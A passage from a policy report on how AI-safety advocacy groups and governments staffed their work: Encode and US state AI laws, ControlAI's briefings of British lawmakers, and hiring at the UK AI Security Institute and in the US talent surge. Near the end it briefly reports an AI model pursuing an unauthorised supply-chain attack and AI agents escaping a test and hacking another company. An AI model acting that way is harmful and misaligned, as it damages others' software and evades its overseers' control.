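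Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed what City & State (2025) called a complete rewrite. She reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it.

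Encode says it helped pass the act, but it was Bores who negotiated with Governor Hochul. Revanur believes California's law made New York's easier to pass, since governors feel safer following another state. California's law also gave Hochul a weaker text to insist on.

### Where the state laws stand

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York enacted its promised amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act's new state office will receive the companies' reports.

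Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices. Encode supported the bill and appeared beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed it. The Illinois law weakens the objection that California's compromise would set a low standard everywhere, although the compromise did set one for a time in New York.

As of early December, Congress had not overridden these laws, despite repeated attempts. The laws still depend on enforcement. Revanur worries that state offices may lack experts and money, and may be less able than the federal government to protect secrets they receive from AI companies.

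### Youth or borrowed seniority?

Encode worked with a sitting senator, Wiener, so it did not need a former one on its staff. Wiener knew how to get a bill through the legislature and decided which provisions to give up. Newsom's experts gave the second bill an authority that no advocacy group could have supplied. The law Encode can take credit for would probably not have passed without Wiener and these experts.

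Legislators might have passed a weaker law without Encode. A legislator handles many bills at once and cannot spend the year assembling letters from actors or checking each amendment for its effect on internal models. Encode contributed mostly labour and subject knowledge, which new entrants can supply.

Unlike mixed staffing, working through a senior ally doesn't require paying a salary, but the ally keeps control. Encode could not stop Scott Wiener from dropping outside audits from his bill, although Revanur considered them central to it. The group also has to find a senior person who already agrees with it, and most legislatures don't have a member like Wiener.

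### How ControlAI got its meetings

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. About three of its nine to 15 staff were policy advisers who briefed British lawmakers, and it hired no outside lobbyists. One of the advisers described the first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez).

She began with lawmakers who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to others who had never heard of her. More of them agreed to meet than she expected. When she got no reply, she kept writing. She says that nobody was angry and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

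By mid-May 2025 she had briefed over 70 lawmakers, usually with a colleague and for about 45 minutes each. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Around 80 to 85% of the lawmakers knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT, and one aide told her it was only good for chicken recipes.

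García Martínez thought she lacked the authority to tell a lawmaker that AI might cause human extinction, so she opened with a 2023 statement to that effect and let the lawmaker read the names of those who had signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. Some lawmakers suspected the companies of exaggerating to attract investment, so she pointed out that Hinton had left Google to speak freely. She also brought opinion polls and press articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep.

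She kept about 80% of her pitch the same and used the rest to try new arguments, which she tested on aides first because they gave franker feedback. One in three lawmakers she met agreed to support the campaign publicly. ControlAI later reported a rate of about one in two, perhaps because its staff had improved or because lawmakers were reassured that others had already signed.

### How impressive are 125 signatures?

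*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, is the fullest assessment of the campaign. It reports 125 signatures by 5 May 2026 and more than 160 meetings. Its authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They declare this conflict of interest and conclude that the campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics.

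Their own figures support the claim about speed better than the claim about efficiency. The last column below divides the number of signatures by the estimated time of the staff who worked on outreach to lawmakers.

| Campaign | Signatures | Duration | Staff working on lawmakers | Signatures per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
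| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI did about as well per person as Zero Hour, arguably its closest equivalent. Zero Hour had over 75,000 registered supporters and an issue that Parliament already took seriously, so matching it was an achievement for newcomers. But the signatures are not equally valuable. The Big Ask, a climate campaign, asked for less than ControlAI did, and Britain passed a binding climate law in 2008. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the smaller legislatures and only about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

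In the worked example, three new entrants would produce 0.8 units of useful work in 16 months, and one senior hire would produce 2.5. To outdo ControlAI's advisers by the same ratio in meetings alone, a veteran would have to hold about 500. So the example seems wrong about newcomers whose job is to explain an unfamiliar subject to many people, although a veteran might do better than the advisers by arranging three meetings with the right minister.

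ControlAI had little access of that kind. It briefed the prime minister's office, but between late 2024 and the end of 2025 the authors found only about one documented ministerial meeting for it, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies. The industry meetings covered many subjects besides safety, so the comparison exaggerates the imbalance in lobbying on safety.

### What followed in Parliament

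The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the first, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened his speech by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare it (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). Between the debates, a government minister told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

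In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties backed it. In a July PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel was still urging the Lords to take it up.

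On 8 September he introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders, and require the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI drafted the bill with Daniel Greenberg, an experienced parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

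The government refused. The bill's next debate was due on 13 November, but such bills very rarely become law without government support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. ControlAI has put its subject on Parliament's agenda but has not changed British law.

ControlAI's supporters can also point to Burnham's appointment of an AI minister who attends cabinet. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords who speaks for the campaign, called the appointment significant in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). ControlAI deserves little credit for it without better evidence, because a new prime minister had many other reasons to promote AI policy, including its economic importance.

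Like Encode, ControlAI acquired seniority over time. It began by emailing a stranger, and former ministers eventually signed its letters. None of them had to join its staff, and the newcomers recruited most of them in person. An organisation short of money could copy this more easily than it could pay a former minister's salary. But signing a letter does not commit a former minister to more demanding work, such as spending a week persuading the Treasury.

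### When newcomers can get in

Both groups worked on a subject that few legislators understood. When ControlAI started, the US representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. No lobbyist had spent 20 years on the subject, and lawmakers who wanted to learn about it had few other people to ask. Newcomers therefore faced much less competition than they would have on a subject like farm subsidies.

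A small legislature also helps. California has 120 legislators, against 535 in Congress, and one determined senator can advance a bill a long way. The British Parliament is larger than Congress, so a better explanation for ControlAI's success there is that members have few staff. An MP typically employs three to five people, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords employ nobody. A free briefing is more useful to them than to a US senator with a legislative staff.

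Public support made the lawmakers' decision safer. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. Questions like this one tend to get high agreement, and voters may care much more about other issues, but a lawmaker risks little by signing a popular statement that binds nobody. Encode's supporters, by contrast, wanted provisions that would cost companies money, and they got some of them on the second attempt, after many concessions.

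These conditions can disappear quickly. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that Orpheus alone held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Large companies soon sent their own lobbyists. By 2024, after months of talks with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced AI was so dangerous, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Lieu, the first legislator to sign, was by then co-chairing the House's AI task force with Obernolte, and said he would need to know what the threat was before he could legislate.

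A signature can therefore mean little a year later unless someone keeps visiting the person who signed. ControlAI's advisers could do that in Britain without being senior. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings in Washington without getting a bill passed, and new entrants there now have to compete with thousands of lobbyists who work on AI.

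## The UK AI Security Institute and the US talent surge: hiring experts into government quickly

ControlAI's advisers briefed lawmakers from outside government. In 2023 the British and American governments decided they needed their own AI experts quickly. Britain put its recruits into one new organisation, while the United States spread them across its agencies. Britain still has its team, but most of the American recruits had left by spring 2025.

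### From taskforce to institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November and took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025. It mainly tests the most advanced models.

The AI Security Institute's early leaders were senior mainly because of their technical skill. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, served as research director. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. According to the institute, Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a later research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

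Few of these people had spent their careers in government, so AISI also hired people who had. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and some of the policy staff came from the prime minister's office. AISI therefore hired people with different kinds of seniority instead of looking for one person who had them all.

The senior researchers then needed teams. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for people to build and lead groups working on loss of control and on companies' safeguards. It also wanted research engineers for those groups.

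### Pay and the hiring exception

British civil service jobs normally require fair and open competition, which takes time. The people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help.

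The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the civil service needs it. AISI's parent department argued that the work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission agreed to try "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for certain types of role without open competition. AISI had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the exemption. The Commission later raised the limit and extended the method to other organisations.

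The Commission does not report how long AISI itself takes to hire someone. AISI would find it difficult to hire someone in a week, because its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* lists one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical candidates. But AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, and not every post requires security vetting.

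AISI also pays technical staff far more than their civil service grade would allow, by adding a "technical talent allowance". An AISI job notice, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, gives these bands:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–39,280 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–52,505 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–59,195 |
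| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–66,230 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 |

The allowance makes up more than half of the top salary. AISI still cannot match pay at AI companies, where top researchers can earn millions, so anyone who leaves such a job for AISI has given some evidence of commitment.

AISI's narrow pay range makes senior people relatively cheap. A level 7 hire costs only about 2.2 times as much as one at the bottom of level 3, whereas the worked example assumed a ratio of three. At AISI's ratio, the money for one senior hire would buy an average of about 6 units of useful work from new entrants, compared with 10.35 from the senior hire. This helps only an employer that can persuade senior people to accept £145,000.

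### Who works there in 2026

AISI had over 100 technical staff in 2026, as well as policy and operations teams. It does not say how many are senior, but a starting salary of £65,000 suggests that few of the technical staff are complete beginners. In October it listed eight openings, at least four of them for a director, a team lead or a senior engineer. These openings are a poor guide to the seniority of its existing staff, because they show only the roles it still needs to fill.

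AISI kept working after many of its early leaders left or reduced their roles, as CSET did after Jason Matheny left. AISI now lists Gal and Irving as former staff. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons but remains vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

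### The American talent surge

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started a "National AI Talent Surge" across the federal government. The Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) describes two ways in which agencies could hire faster:

- Direct hire authority let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for six types of job, including data scientist and computer engineer. About 30% of the AI-related job announcements used it.
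- Excepted service appointments let them fill temporary posts quickly, for up to four years, and change the qualifications required.

Agencies could also recruit through special programmes, some for senior technologists and others for people early in their careers.

| Programme | Recruits | Work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Senior | Advising an agency for a year | 34 due in 2024 |
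| US Digital Service | Senior | Improving public services | 23 hired by April 2024, 8 more due by May |
| US Digital Corps | Early-career | Two-year fellowship, then a permanent federal job | 80 due in 2024 |
| Homeland Security AI Corps | AI technologists | Using AI within the department | About 50 |

The two fellowships planned to bring in more than two early-career technologists for every senior one. The programmes placed people in different agencies and did not pair senior fellows with juniors, so this was not mixed staffing.

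The US Digital Service alone attracted 3,109 applicants, of whom 507 had relevant AI skills. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people outside these programmes. They planned to hire over 500 more by autumn 2025 and said they needed a further 350. By July 2024 the surge had brought in more than 200 technologists, according to Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*.

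These totals include "AI-enabling" staff such as product managers, lawyers and recruiters. Many of the AI specialists worked on shortening Social Security waits, simplifying tax returns or helping veterans follow their medical care. The surge was therefore only partly an attempt to govern AI, and few of its recruits appear to have worked on catastrophic risk.

### How many were left in 2025

Angelica Quirarte, who recruited for the surge, told TIME that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* reports her estimate that about 10% of them, or roughly 25 people, were still in the federal government by late April 2025. This is one recruiter's estimate, and she had herself resigned after 23 days under the new administration. Some of those who left would have gone anyway, because Presidential Innovation Fellows serve for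 only a year.

Recent hires were easy to remove because federal employees typically spend their first year on probation, with weaker protection against dismissal. The administration fired probationary staff in large numbers. A court later ruled those firings illegal but did not order agencies to take many of the people back, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The administration also dismissed fixed-term staff and closed 18F, a technology office that had helped build a free tax-filing service. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency took over the US Digital Service, which became the US DOGE Service, as Lawfare notes.

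Seniority gave these recruits little protection from dismissal, because a veteran engineer in their eighth month was on probation just like a recent graduate. In the worked example, a senior hired in June 2024 and dismissed in February 2025 would have produced 0.5 units, since they would have produced nothing in the first six months, while three new entrants would have produced 0.4.

Dismissals were only part of the loss of staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 technology staff left the government between 20 January and the end of 2025, and that layoffs accounted for only about 450 of them. Most of the others retired, resigned or accepted an offer to leave with pay. Many former staff say they did not leave voluntarily, because they were threatened with layoffs or could no longer bear the working conditions. GAO's *Federal Agency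 Workforce Changes* (2026), from Congress's audit office, adds that the administration froze most hiring at the same time, with exemptions for areas such as national security.

The government soon wanted such people again, and in late 2025 it launched the US Tech Force to hire 1,000 early-career technologists. The programme had received about 6,000 applications by early February 2026. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, which promotes good government, complained that some new programmes duplicated teams the administration had closed. He also feared that the administration would choose loyalists over experts.

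### What slows emergency hiring

The surge took months even with the president's support, but a crisis such as the theft of a powerful model might require outside experts within days. *Building AI surge capacity*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy released before LawAI published it, identifies the main obstacles to bringing in experts quickly. It draws partly on interviews with people in government, companies and universities.

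The first obstacle is procedure. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and each has a drawback:

- The law that let Georgetown lend Ben Buchanan to the White House does not cover for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.
- Agencies can appoint someone from a company as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that regular employees already do.
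- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the government cannot share the cost with the person's usual employer.

New staff then wait a few weeks for building passes, computers and access to files. A security clearance can add months, and the citizenship requirement excludes many researchers at leading AI companies.

With delays like these, a government that needs help this week would get nothing from either a senior hire or a new entrant.

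Company shares are another obstacle. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or options, and a federal employee who owns them may have a conflict of interest in decisions affecting the company. Few people would sell a valuable stake to work for the government for six weeks. Candidates may also worry that rules on former officials will restrict their later careers. Agencies can sometimes grant a waiver or exclude the person from certain decisions, but their lawyers need to arrange this before a crisis.

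Doctoral students and recent PhD graduates often have up-to-date skills and no such shares. They may therefore be quicker to appoint than a senior company researcher, an advantage unrelated to salary, though they are less used to working under pressure.

Finally, hiring officials may be unable to tell good candidates from bad ones. Federal recruiters often rely on advanced degrees, which some excellent AI researchers don't have, and many hiring teams are understaffed. AISI tests candidates' technical skills and has senior researchers who can judge the results. An agency that starts with beginners may have nobody who can do this, which is a strong reason to recruit a few senior researchers first.

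The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends a national reserve corps of already vetted experts who keep their normal jobs until the government needs them. The delay from vetting would then come before a crisis, when it does less harm. But companies might refuse to release their best people during a crisis because they would need them too.

### What the British experts produced

AISI has produced more than the American surge, at least on dangerous AI. It tests leading models before and after release, and it built Inspect, a free testing tool that other researchers also use. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of testing, found that AI was improving rapidly in biology, chemistry, software engineering and cyber attacks, and that companies' safeguards were improving too.

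In October 2026 the AI Security Institute examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Earlier that month it had set out which practices it thought AI companies most urgently needed to adopt. Much of this work requires technical experience, so there is a strong case for hiring skilled people to do it.

It is less clear that senior staff persuaded companies to share unreleased models. Former colleagues at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have trusted them, but AISI also had the prime minister's support. The American AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and its successor had only slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025. A government's authority may matter more for access than the size or fame of its team, though how useful that access is depends on the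 staff's skill.

AISI's warnings also reach decision-makers. On 29 November 2026, its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned about the pace of AI development. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One passage said that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AISI also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and that Burnham called for a G20 agreement in 2027.

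Few advocacy groups could get a prime minister to quote them within a day. But the speech has not yet changed any rules, and Burnham had already put AI on his G20 agenda. Companies can also ignore AISI's findings if their commitments are voluntary. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair asked in September whether such commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

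The same letter shows that hiring from industry and losing people to it can cause problems in Britain too. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. The committee's chair called this a clear conflict of interest.

### Why the British team lasted

Only Britain kept most of what it had built, and the reason seems to be mainly political. AISI survived a change of governing party in 2024 and another change of prime minister in 2026, and none of these governments wanted to close it. In the United States, Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order behind the hiring surge. Seniority cannot explain the difference, because both countries hired senior people. Job security is not an obvious explanation either, because Britain's hiring exemptions are also meant for fixed periods.

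AISI also benefited from being a single organisation with its own budget of £66 million a year and a job that ministers could easily describe. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American recruits were spread across more than 15 agencies, where a few AI specialists were easier to cut. The small US centre that tests models also outlasted most of the talent surge.

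A lasting team gives senior people time to be useful. In the worked example, someone who joined AISI in January 2024 and left in September 2026 would have produced 6.75 units, more than 13 times as much as the American senior dismissed after eight months. A donor who pays for fellows in government could therefore ask whether the host office is likely to survive the next election, as well as how much influence it has now.

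But political support can come with changes to an organisation's aims. When AISI dropped "Safety" from its name, Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, said the new name reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud is far from a catastrophic risk, but AISI has continued to study how to control AI systems that do not behave as intended, and in its November letter it raised the possibility of AI improving itself without human involvement. So far, the new name does not seem to have caused much mission drift.
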